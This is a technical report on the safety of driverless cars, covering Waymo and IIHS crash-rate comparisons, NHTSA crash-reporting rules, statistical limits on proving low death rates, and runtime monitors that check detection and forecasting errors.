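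Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can repair or withdraw every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Deciding when to do so is difficult. Koopman recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. He asks what criteria a company should apply when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars. Pausing for a few hours a day would have meant fewer rides, but it would have removed the risk Waymo's cars posed to children at bus stops while engineers looked for the cause.

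### When stopping is itself hazardous

Stopping is usually the safest response to uncertainty, but a minimal risk condition can be a stop in a live traffic lane, where the danger depends on what is around the car. On a freeway, a driver approaching a stationary robotaxi at 65 mph needs about 100 metres to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and hard braking on a dry road. On a city street, the collision risk is much lower, but the car may block people who urgently need to get past.

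San Francisco's fire department recorded three such cases during the power cut, or about one for every 530 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops. The true share could be higher, because the city's records are incomplete, and it would probably be lower on an ordinary day with fewer emergency calls. A planner that treats every stop as harmless does not account for this risk, which grows the longer the car stays stopped.

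Moving out of the way is not always safer than staying stopped, as Cruise's collision showed. To choose correctly, the ADS has to determine whether anyone is near or under the car, what is approaching, and whether there is a clear space to move into. These are detection and forecasting tasks, and the ADS may have stopped because it could not do them reliably.

Flooding presents the same choice. In April 2026 a Waymo car slowed for floodwater and then drove into it. On November 18, during a storm in San Francisco, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Making the cars more cautious about entering water would prevent some accidents like the one in April but would block more streets. Reducing both problems requires estimating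 the water's depth more accurately or routing cars around the flood before they reach it.

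## Fleet crash statistics: what they can and cannot show

A single failure, such as a stalled robotaxi or a wrong answer from a remote agent, does not show whether driverless cars hurt people more or less often than human drivers do. That comparison requires a count of driverless-car crashes, the distance the cars drove and a comparable crash rate for human drivers. In the United States, a federal order requires companies to report crashes, but no federal rule makes them publish the distance.

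### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. They cover crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was active at impact or in the 30 seconds before it.

A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The same deadline applies if any vehicle in the crash strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company reports less serious crashes monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it reports a crash only if its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

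The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that companies no longer have to report minor crashes in which another driver hits their car. Counts from before and after June 2025 cover different sets of crashes, so a drop in reports would not prove the cars had become safer.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative (the written account of the crash). Outsiders need these items to study detection and forecasting. Without the version, they cannot tie a crash to a software release, and the narrative is the main place a report could mention that the car missed or misjudged someone.

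In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA declined to require companies to report fleet mileage or near-misses under the order because of the extra work involved. It describes the order as a way to detect defects early, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still demand mileage data in an individual investigation, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

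### Waymo's rates against human rates

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. On its safety data hub, it compares 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving in the same parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The human crash rate covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and is calculated from police crash records and estimates of distance driven. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has few freeway miles. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes missing from police records.

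The human and Waymo crash rates both count crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision with a robotaxi usually adds only one to Waymo's. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look much worse than it is.

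For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles and the human benchmark is 3.77. The reduction is:

1 − 0.67/3.77 = 82%

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance. The intervals are approximate and account for chance variation in Waymo's counts, but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
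|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Besides chance, the estimates depend on how crashes are counted. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries is based on three crashes, and Waymo excludes cases whose police reports it has not yet obtained.

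Waymo's own researchers do this analysis. Their methods come from peer-reviewed papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Journal reviewers do not check each update of the hub, but Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculations.

The hub does not adjust for time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did so in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, for 127 million miles up to September 2025. They found reductions of 82% for any injury (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% for airbag deployments (80% to 93%) and 90% for serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

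The adjustments for place, time and unreported crashes each raise the human crash rate, which makes Waymo look better by comparison. Each adjustment has a sound reason. But human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., probably in part because more drivers are drunk or tired, so a benchmark weighted towards those hours compares Waymo with more of these drivers.

### An independent check and its limits

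The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicate filings, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and removed about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident was on private property, was not a real crash or happened while a human was driving. They then read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the remaining crashes met or possibly met that standard.

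IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of these were driverless Waymo crashes, in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few for a meaningful comparison.

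Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes without adjusting for neighbourhood or time of day, almost the same as Waymo's adjusted figure of 82%. This is good evidence that the reduction does not come from Waymo's adjustments. But both analyses use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so Teoh and colleagues' analysis is independent of Waymo only in its method.

The reports may also understate how serious some crashes were. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the narratives that companies had filed. Of the 512 crashes for which another field in the report named a police agency, 237 (46%) had a narrative that did not mention the police and made the crash seem too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues relied largely on narratives, so they may have undercounted Waymo's crashes. Even if the true number were twice the 64 they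 counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

Streetsblog (2026) objects that human drivers are far too low a standard, because they include people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, whom a well-designed ADS should beat easily. Waymo replies that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models with human drivers. This answers only part of the objection, because newer cars have better safety features but their drivers can still be drunk.

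Empty cars also lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a robotaxi with no passengers. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi and 44% of those with an occupied one. This probably has only a modest effect on Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags deploy in empty cars too and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

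### Tesla, Zoox and fleets outside the United States

For other companies, data on miles driven is missing. IIHS counted 10 Zoox crashes and 50 Cruise crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Ten crashes would put Zoox's crash rate slightly above the human average if its cars had driven 2 million miles, but at a quarter of that average if they had driven 10 million.

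The IIHS study ends before Tesla opened its robotaxi service in 2025, so it offers no evidence about those cars. IIHS says Waymo is the only company that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

Statistics for "driverless cars" can describe almost only Waymo. Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the company had entered "None" for the type of driver, and got 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Cruise had entered "Remote" for its driverless cars, so the sample left out their crashes.

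The federal order applies only to US roads, so it does not cover the Chinese fleets of Apollo Go and Pony AI. Baidu's quarterly distance for Apollo Go is not enough for a fair comparison with human drivers, which would also require the driverless share of that distance, a matching count of crashes and a human crash rate for the same streets.

### How many miles would prove a low death rate

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little direct evidence about them. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death and its true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

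e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. A company needs 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its fleet's rate is below 1.09, near the bottom of that range.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that distance, but the calculation requires zero deaths in any crash involving the fleet, even if another driver was to blame. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Teoh and colleagues found no such deaths through the end of 2024. Waymo's hub combines deaths with serious injuries because, the company says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The national rate covers rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark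 for a city fleet.

Proving a small improvement takes much longer. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the company would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that the rate was lower. At Waymo's recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, that would take 25 years.

The same arithmetic applies to serious injuries in a single city. Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. By the end of June 2026, the expected number had risen to about 1.9 and Waymo still had none, a result that the same hypothetical fleet would have a 15% chance of matching.

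Waymo's results for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are much more certain than its results for deaths, because fatal crashes are rarer. The injury and airbag results make a lower death rate likely, but only if the ratio of deaths to injuries is similar for robotaxis and human drivers.

### Old miles and new software

These calculations treat the fleet as one driver whose skill never changes. But Waymo keeps updating its software, and its hub combines the miles from every release. Waymo argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are reasonable, but the combined figure changes slowly when performance worsens.

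If a new software release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate to 1.34 per million miles, and the fleet drove 50 million miles with it, the reduction compared with human drivers would be 64% for that release. But the reduction across all miles would only fall from 82% to about 79%.

If the count restarts with each release, even an excellent release could be replaced long before it has driven enough miles to show that it is safe. After 50 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is still 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

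Miles driven before a software update remain relevant if the update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, but the size of the update is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changes. For example, the millions of miles driven before Waymo's August 2025 release provided no evidence about the school-bus fault that the release introduced.

Crash statistics from one operating area also cannot show how a fleet will handle new conditions when that area expands. Waymo's record on surface streets could not show how its cars would handle freeway construction zones, and failures in those zones led to California's freeway ban.

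### What crash counts reveal about detection and forecasting

Many reported crashes mainly reflect other people's driving. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The driverless car was stationary at impact in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Waymo reports that 41% of its collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

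Of the 183 injury crashes on Waymo's hub, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Most of the 88 crashes were therefore probably other drivers hitting a Waymo car, and a better pedestrian detector would have prevented few of them.

Some crashes in which a robotaxi was hit from behind may have begun with a detection error. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a phantom object and the driver behind hits it, the federal file lists the robotaxi as the struck vehicle, just as it would if the car had been waiting at a red light. Jang found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary in rear-end crashes, and took this as a sign that abrupt braking was not inflating the numbers. But a car braking hard is still moving, so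 this result cannot rule out that effect.

The federal form has no field for a missed detection or a wrong forecast, and companies seldom volunteer one in the narrative. Waymo's apparent first report of the May 2026 crash in Austin did not mention that its car had lost sight of a police officer. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo car brakes hard needlessly and causes two other cars to collide, the crash does not raise Waymo's rate.

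Low crash counts provide some evidence about forecasting errors. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. A fleet that often misread oncoming or crossing traffic would be unlikely to have so few, so Waymo's serious forecasting errors at intersections are either rare or usually corrected in time. But the count does not show how much of the difference is due to good forecasts rather than fast braking, cautious driving or routes that avoid difficult turns.

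Crash statistics leave out dangerous acts that don't end in a collision. Waymo linked its school-bus fault to 12 police citations but no collisions, so its crash rates would be the same if every car had waited for the children. The distance the cars drove while passing the buses also counts towards the fleet's crash-free miles.

### A low crash rate and a serious defect

If a child had been injured, Waymo would have had eight pedestrian injury crashes instead of seven, and its reduction in such crashes would have fallen only from 93% to about 91%. A rare fault can therefore recur for months in a fleet that is, on average, much safer than human drivers.

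A city deciding whether robotaxis should replace human drivers needs crash rates that show which of them injures more people per mile. Deciding whether a fault needs repair requires a different comparison. NHTSA asks whether the fault creates an unreasonable risk, and the natural comparison is with the same car without the fault. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus is more dangerous than one that waits, even if its software avoids many collisions elsewhere.

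The two comparisons can conflict while a repair is in progress. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, a pause would have protected children at bus stops but might have put some riders into cars with human drivers. If the pause had shifted 5,000 miles a day to human drivers, there would have been about one extra injury crash every 73 school days, based on Waymo's published injury rates for Austin of 0.52 per million miles for its own cars and 3.25 for human drivers. Estimating the harm to children that a pause would have prevented requires the number of illegal passes during those hours and the chance that a pass would hit a child, and crash statistics contain neither.

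## Experiments with onboard monitors: which errors a car can catch itself

Crash statistics cannot show whether a car could have noticed its own mistake in time to correct it. A runtime monitor is a separate check that raises an alarm while the car is driving if the detector's or forecaster's output is probably wrong.

Most monitors compute a score, such as how strongly two sensors disagree, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of real errors that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a random frame with an error scores higher than a random frame without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

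### False alarms at ten frames a second

A monitor that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 0.7 miles at 25 mph. If errors occur in one frame in 10,000 and the monitor detects 90% of them, only about one alarm in 12 flags an actual error.

Engineers can reduce false alarms with a persistence rule, which triggers an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. Requiring three frames delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph covers 3.6 metres. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours.

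But false alarms cluster in time, just as missed detections do. If each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 36 flagged frames form about 3.6 runs an hour, and 2.9 of those last long enough to pass the three-frame rule. Requiring ten frames still leaves 1.4 false alarms an hour. It also adds a delay of 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels 16 metres, half the stopping distance in the earlier example.

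### The detector's own uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. If the networks disagree about an object, at least one of them is wrong. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four copies of a lidar detector, PointPillars, from different random starting points. They gave each detected car a score for spatial disagreement:

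u = 1 − average overlap between pairs of boxes

If three networks report a car and their boxes overlap by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, u is 0.2. A second score is one minus the networks' average confidence, counting any network that reports no box as zero. The system rejects a detection if its score is above the threshold.

Patel and Jung looked for thresholds that would keep wrong detections to 1% of those accepted, averaged over frames. The thresholds that met this limit typically kept no more than a third of the correct detections. The monitor would therefore typically remove at least two of every three correctly detected cars from the planner's list, which is far more dangerous than letting through the wrong detections it was meant to stop.

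A threshold can also work less well when conditions change. With a looser limit of 10%, one threshold rejected 92% of wrong detections on nuScenes but only 75% on KITTI, with a separately trained ensemble. Another threshold let through 9% wrong detections on nuScenes in clear weather and 17% in rain, even though AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A good AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a fixed threshold will remain safe.

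Those results count each frame as independent evidence, but neighbouring frames show the same cars. If each recording counts only once, showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets the 1% limit takes at least 299 recordings without an accepted error (ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), rounded up). The nuScenes validation set has 150. On that count, Patel and Jung could not show that any threshold met or broke the 1% limit in new conditions.

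Conformal prediction uses labelled recordings to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied one form of it to YOLOv8x, a camera detector. In this preliminary work, they chose the highest confidence threshold that satisfied

n/(n + 1) × average miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ miss budget

where n is the number of labelled images. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, the measured miss rate must be no higher than 19.2%. The guarantee then covers the average miss rate on new images from the same conditions.

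Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% on held-out images, while producing 1.6 to 6.2 phantom objects per image. The method worked much less well at night. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and thresholds set for night scenes met the 20% limit on misses only by producing 43 to 117 phantom objects per image, too many for any planner to brake for. The method also requires the car to identify its current conditions, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

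*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found ensembles mainly overconfident in the crowded scenes of nuScenes. And if every network in the ensemble misses a pedestrian, there is no box to score for uncertainty.

### Signs of a missed object inside the detector

A detector's internal values may contain signs of an error even when its object list does not. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored CenterPoint, the lidar detector from the earlier benchmarks. They reduced each channel of its internal values to five statistics, including the mean and the maximum. A small network then used these statistics from four labelled frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that CenterPoint had missed a person or object.

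The test used 6,019 nuScenes frames. A frame counted as an error if CenterPoint had no matching detection within 3 metres of a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. About 15% of the frames were errors.

| Error frames detected | Error-free frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At its standard setting, the monitor detected 66% of error frames and raised false alarms on 37% of error-free frames. About one alarm in four was correct. At ten frames a second, that false-alarm rate would mean nearly four false alarms every second. Using several frames helped a little; a single-frame version needed an 82% false-alarm rate to detect 95% of errors.

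CenterPoint's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded frames are more likely to contain a missed object, but also more likely to contain at least one very confident detection.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a similar monitor for camera detectors. With one detector, it missed only 3% of error frames on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, but 20% on KITTI. The 3% means little without a false-alarm rate, which they do not report, because a monitor that flagged every frame would miss no errors.

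### Unfamiliar scenes

An out-of-distribution test asks whether the current scene resembles the training data. A common method fits a probability density p to the detector's internal features z for familiar scenes, and raises an alarm if

−log p(z) > threshold

*OCCUQ* (2025) applies this method to a network that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. On artificially corrupted nuScenes scenes, the method detected unfamiliar input better than an ensemble did.

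False alarms are common here too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) tests a method for detecting unfamiliar lidar points individually. When set to detect 95% of these points, the method also flagged 40% of familiar ones. In one scene, an ensemble used for comparison missed a placard completely but flagged the edge between a pavement and some plants.

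The problem is worse when unfamiliar objects are rare. One ensemble in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 2.7 out of 100, because unfamiliar points were so scarce that false alarms far outnumbered correct ones.

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar objects would not reliably catch errors, because a detector may handle a strange vehicle correctly and miss an ordinary pedestrian in a dark coat.

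### Disagreement between sensors, frames and the map

Sensors that cover the same area should report the same objects. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone built an early monitor on this principle for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tested it in a simulator (*Monitoring of Perception Systems*, 2022). It compared the object lists from lidar, radar, camera and the combined system in pairs, checking whether the two lists had the same number of objects, whether matching objects were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their classes agreed.

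A failed check shows that at least one list is wrong, but not which one. The monitor therefore combined all 18 checks to find the most probable set of faults. If the camera's list conflicts with both the lidar and radar lists, and those two match, the fault is probably in the camera's list.

Antonante and colleagues staged ten kinds of scenario, including a hidden pedestrian and an overturned truck. Most versions of the monitor detected over 80% of the samples with a fault, and over 90% of their alarms were correct. Finding the source of a fault was harder. A version that combined the checks by probability identified 67% of faults. These scenarios were meant to cause errors, so false alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary driving. The researchers do not give a rate of false alarms per error-free frame.

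In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 19 mph and needed only 1.4 seconds of braking to stop. The monitor raised no false alarms in ten runs in varied light and weather, though a monitor with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each run would also raise none in ten runs about a third of the time.

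The same checks can compare successive frames from one sensor, after adjusting each object's earlier position for its speed. When these comparisons were added, the share of the best version's fault identifications that were correct rose from about 90% to 97%. A car may also be able to expose a fault by moving. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, then uses control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart.

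A car can also compare its detections with a stored map. If a mapped lane runs straight through a row of detected cones, either the map is out of date or the cones are false detections, and either way the car has reason to slow down. Antonante and colleagues mention earlier work on detecting map changes this way but did not test it in their own experiment.

### Logical rules over time

Engineers can also write explicit rules that a plausible object list must satisfy. For example, if the list contains a person within 20 metres, then half a second later it must still contain an object near that person's expected position, unless the person has left the sensors' view. Temporal logic expresses such rules in a form that software can check in every frame. The alarm comes only when a rule fails, so the rule above has a half-second delay. Antonante and colleagues list several methods of this type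 but do not test them, so the detection rates they report do not apply here.

A simple monitor might have caught the error in the 2018 Tempe crash. If it had raised an alarm whenever an object's class changed three times within two seconds, then by the NTSB's timeline the alarm would have come at least 2.7 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop with firm braking. But distant objects with few lidar points may change class often, and nobody has published how many false alarms this rule would have caused on Uber's other drives.

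### Monitors of forecasts

The simplest forecast monitor waits a moment, then checks whether the forecast had assigned a high probability to the observed movement. It produces many irrelevant alarms because some forecasting errors pose no danger, such as failing to predict that a car would turn away from the robotaxi.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed an alarm based on how forecast errors affect the car's plan. Their monitor samples possible futures from the forecast, calculates the planner's penalty for each, and compares these with the penalty for what actually happens. With 20 sampled futures, for example, it could raise an alarm if the actual penalty is at least as high as 19 of the sampled penalties. It also identifies the road user responsible for the alarm.

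The researchers labelled 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan by hand and found harmful errors in 3.5%. The table gives the best setting for four of the monitors they compared.

| Monitor | False alarms | Missed harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of penalties | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case movement by others | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed movement | 45.9% | 24.5% |

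Choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes all four look better than they are. When Farid and colleagues set their monitor in advance to miss no more than 5% of harmful errors, it missed 13.9%, partly because the formula's definition of a harmful error differed from that of the people labelling the data.

Even with the better figures, only about 28% of alarms in this test would have pointed to a harmful error. If harmful errors affected one forecast in 10,000, the share would fall to about one alarm in 900. The monitor also can detect an error only after the situation has become worse than forecast, so it can shorten a dangerous mistake but cannot prevent it from starting.

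### What the car can do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how much information it gives and how often it is false. TRIM signals that the car has missed something ahead but not where it is, so the car can only drive more cautiously in general. Slowing from 40 to 30 mph shortens the stopping distance in the earlier example from 32 to about 20 metres. At a gentle 2 m/s², this slowdown takes 2.2 seconds and is unlikely to cause a rear-end collision. Braking hard at every alarm would create the same danger as braking for phantom objects.

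If the monitor identifies which output is faulty, the car can ignore it and keep driving using the others. Aslam, Habib and colleagues designed a system that can do this in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026). When several detectors disagree about an object close enough to matter, the system excludes the one that differs from the majority. In an unfamiliar scene, it switches to a simpler method that clusters lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. It can also make an emergency stop or alert a remote operator, though remote assistance is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

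The team tested parts of this design on a Volkswagen in a parking lot. In one test, they put a picture of a car on a box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network detected no vehicle, and the test car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, there was no majority to follow, so stopping was sensible. In another test, the monitor flagged a person lying in the road as unfamiliar, and the car stopped. After the detector was retrained on recordings of that scene, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged them.

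These demonstrations gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and the second result does not show that the retrained detector would recognise a different person lying on a different road. Aslam and colleagues had also not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler lidar method, which would let a car keep driving safely after an alarm.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Suppose a detector and its monitor each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But if half of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as smoke that blocks both, they fail together about one time in 200, or 50 times as often.

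Shared sensors are one such cause. If lidar receives no reflection from a pedestrian, a monitor that reads the lidar detector's internal values cannot detect her either. In the deer simulation, the deer left the radar's view for a few metres while both the camera and lidar detectors missed it. Their lists agreed, so the alarm stopped although the deer was still there.

Shared training data can have the same effect even with different sensors. If neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector was trained on examples of people lying down, both may miss such a person. The four networks in Patel and Jung's ensemble differed only in their random starting points, so they shared every gap in the training data. Labeling errors can also carry over to the monitor, because a monitor trained on those labels will treat a pedestrian the annotators overlooked as empty road.

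Antonante and colleagues calculated that their checks could always identify up to five simultaneous faults if every check involving a fault failed as it should, and up to three if a check could pass when everything it compared was wrong. Under the weakest assumption, which allows checks to be unreliable more generally, the checks were not guaranteed to identify any faults.

An independent monitor needs different sensors and methods from the system it checks, and preferably different data. A lidar clustering method does not depend on learned classes, but it still fails if the lidar fails. Volvo's factory emergency braking had its own radar and software, so it was much more independent of Uber's system than a second neural network using Uber's sensors would have been. It avoided the pedestrian in most simulations of the Tempe crash.

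### Three recalled faults, reconsidered

No published test has applied these monitors to the utility pole, the fallen scooter rider or the overconfident Zoox forecast, so the following is inferred from the companies' accounts.

Waymo's software had detected the utility pole but gave it a low damage score. A monitor for missed objects would therefore probably not have raised an alarm, and neither would a comparison of camera and lidar positions. A forecast monitor would not have helped either, because the pole did not move. An ensemble of networks could have raised an alarm if its members disagreed about the damage score, but networks with the same training might all have made the same mistake.

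The best candidate is a rule that ignores the score and forbids driving into any tall, solid cluster of lidar points. At an assumed 8 mph, the car needs 2.7 metres to stop, and waiting for three frames adds only 0.7 metres, so the rule would have had time to work. But branches, steam and plastic sheeting can also form such clusters, so the rule might often stop cars in alleys unnecessarily.

**The fallen rider.** Zoox's software could lose track of a person lying right beside a stationary car. If it had been tracking the rider, a rule that compares detections over time could have raised an alarm when a nearby person disappeared without moving away. This is the easiest of the three cases to catch in time because the car only had to stay still. Even a one-second delay would have been acceptable, provided the check finished before the car moved off.

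If the software had never detected the rider, that rule would have had nothing to track. Comparing sensors might also have failed, because a person against the side of the car may be outside every sensor's view. Moving the car to get a better view would have risked injuring the rider. Impact detection, which Zoox says its cars have, avoids these problems because it does not depend on seeing the person. If the car registers an impact, a rule could keep it stationary until someone has checked around it.

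Farid and colleagues' monitor is well suited to catching overconfident forecasts like the one in the Las Vegas error. If the forecaster gave a 99% probability to the other car pulling out, nearly all of 20 sampled futures would show it doing so. When the car stopped instead, the actual penalty would exceed almost all the forecast ones. If the probability were 90%, about two of the 20 futures would include a stop, and the monitor would probably not raise an alarm because the forecast had already adequately indicated that risk to the planner.

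A monitor might have noticed the error too late to help. If the other car was creeping forward at 2 m/s and braked gently to a stop over one second, it would have been a metre behind its forecast position only at the end of that second. A robotaxi at 40 mph covers 18 metres in that time and needs another 32 to stop, so it would have had to be at least 50 metres away when the other car started braking. Zoox has not published how far away it was. The robotaxi did brake hard when the car stopped, so its ordinary forecasts had probably already changed, and a monitor might have gained only a fraction of a second.

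A check made before the robotaxi steered could have come in time. It would test whether the planned path was still safe if the other car stopped, however low a probability the forecaster assigned to that. The path would have failed, and the robotaxi could have slowed in its lane instead. Cars often edge out of driveways, so this check would raise many alarms, but most would slow the robotaxi only slightly.

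## Release checks and field repairs: what quality control has caught

An onboard monitor has at most a few seconds to catch an error, while the company that builds the car has weeks to test new software before release and can repair faults that appear later on the road. Companies have usually changed their software within weeks of a failure, but Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes and passing school buses after the company had released repairs for both problems.

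### Tests before a release

A regression test checks that new software still handles what the old version handled. Engineers run the new version on recordings of past scenes and compare its detections, forecasts and planned paths with the correct ones. After a failure on the road, they normally add that scene to these recordings so that they will notice if the same failure returns.

Passing a release test is stronger evidence when more of the stored scenes are relevant. By the rule used earlier for deaths, if the software handles 300 independent school-bus scenes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped school buses a day (an assumed figure) would still illegally pass about ten of them.

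Rare combinations are harder to cover. Waymo's collision with a utility pole required four conditions at once. If these occurred independently in one scene in 10, 20, 50 and 10, all four would coincide in one scene in 100,000, and a random collection of 10,000 scenes would have a 90% chance of containing no example. In his blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Philip Koopman makes a similar point about the real case, guessing that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and that pulling over exposed the fault. He also asks how a low damage score for poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which Waymo has not explained.

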